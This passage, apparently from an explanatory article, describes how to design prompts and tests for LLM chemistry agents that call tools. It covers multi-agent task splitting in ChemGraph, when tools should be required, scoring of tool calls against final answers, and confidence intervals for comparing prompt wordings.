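Dividing up the work also helps with long simulations. To calculate a reaction's enthalpy change, ChemGraph has to simulate each molecule and combine the results. When one agent did everything, GPT-4o-mini got 40% of the reaction enthalpies right and often mixed up the properties of different molecules. Pham and colleagues then had one agent split up the task, others handle one molecule each, and another combine the results. Accuracy rose to 87%, averaged over three runs of 15 reactions.

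Conceptual questions shouldn't require a tool call. A calculator can be available for any arithmetic, but the prompt should say that the model may also answer questions its tools don't cover. Requiring a call is particularly unhelpful when the question contains a mistake. One of the drug-discovery questions asks for the acidity (pKa) of the cyano group in acetaminophen, which has no cyano group. A tool could confirm that the group is missing but couldn't provide a pKa for it.

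An agent that handles all of these questions needs a prompt with different rules for different tasks. A developer could instruct the model to use RDKit for anything RDKit can compute exactly, to consult the predictor or database for reactions and material properties, and to answer conceptual questions directly. The prompt should also require the agent to report failed calls and to show the tool's value whenever its own answer differs. A few worked examples would help, including one in which the agent correctly calls no tool. Nobody seems to have tested these rules and examples together, so they are only a starting point.

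### A test for the agent

The test should use the same model, tools and program that users will get.

1. Collect questions with known answers for each type of task. Include familiar and obscure molecules, names and SMILES strings, and a few questions that have no valid answer.
2. Write at least five wordings of each question, none of which mentions tools. One could be indirect, and another could ask for only the final value.
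3. Run every wording under four conditions: no tools, a supplied report, a required call, and the model's own choice. For the no-tool condition, remove the tools and their descriptions instead of just forbidding calls.
4. Save the model's raw output, the calls that ran, their inputs and results, and the final answer.
5. Repeat at least part of the test. Pham and colleagues saw scores vary between runs even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible.

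As an invented example, suppose an agent answers 55% of questions correctly without tools, 98% when given the tool's report, 94% when required to call the tool, and 80% when it chooses whether to call. The tool's result can add up to 43 points. The agent loses four of them when it has to make the call itself, perhaps because it copies a SMILES string incorrectly, and another 14 when it can also decide not to call. The developer should therefore focus on getting the agent to call the tool. If the required-call score were also 80%, the problem would more likely be in the inputs or in how the agent uses the results.

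The developer should separately count calls, successful calls, and answers that agree with a result. The first two differ when calls fail. In ChemGraph, GPT-4o-mini averaged 4.9 calls on a task that needs four, because its first attempt often failed and it had to try again.

A successful tool call doesn't guarantee a good answer, so a developer who compares models only by their calls can pick the worse one. In *LLMs for Chemistry and Materials Science through Tree-Search Based Tool Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the choice of tool, its inputs, the returned value and the final answer separately, with GPT-4o grading the final answers. On questions that needed one call, a Llama-3.1-8B model they had trained on chemistry tools obtained the right value 94.5% of the time, but only 69.3% of its final answers passed. GPT-4o-mini obtained the right value slightly less often, at 90.7%,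 but 86.9% of its final answers passed.

The margin of error a test allows should depend on the quantity the agent is asked for. van Weesep and colleagues point out that an error of more than 10% in a molecular weight means the agent has the wrong compound, whereas a 10% error in how strongly a drug binds can be within experimental error.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose an agent calls a tool on 95% of 200 questions with one wording and on 80% of another 200 with a second wording. The difference is 15 percentage points, but it would vary somewhat with a different sample of questions. The usual 95% interval is

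$$0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200}} = 0.15 \pm 0.063$$

The true difference is therefore probably between about 9 and 21 points, enough to show that the wording matters but not exactly how much. A drop from 95% to 90% would be borderline, with an interval from about 0 to 10 points. With only 26 questions per wording, the size of the drug-discovery set, even the 15-point difference would have an interval from roughly −3 to 33 points. Running the same 26 questions five times makes each score more reliable, but it covers less variety than 130 different questions would.

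The formula assumes a separate set of questions for each wording. In the test above, every question appears in every wording, so the developer should compare the decisions question by question. Let $b$ be the number of questions on which the agent calls only with the first wording, and $c$ the number on which it calls only with the second. For $n$ questions, the interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

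If the second wording only removes calls, $b$ is 30 and $c$ is 0, and the interval narrows to about 10 to 20 points. If it also adds ten calls, $b$ is 40 and $c$ is 10, and the interval is about 8 to 22 points.

Neither interval covers wordings that the developer didn't test. If the developer compares the highest- and lowest-scoring of five wordings, chance will inflate the gap between them, so the developer needs to retest both on new questions.
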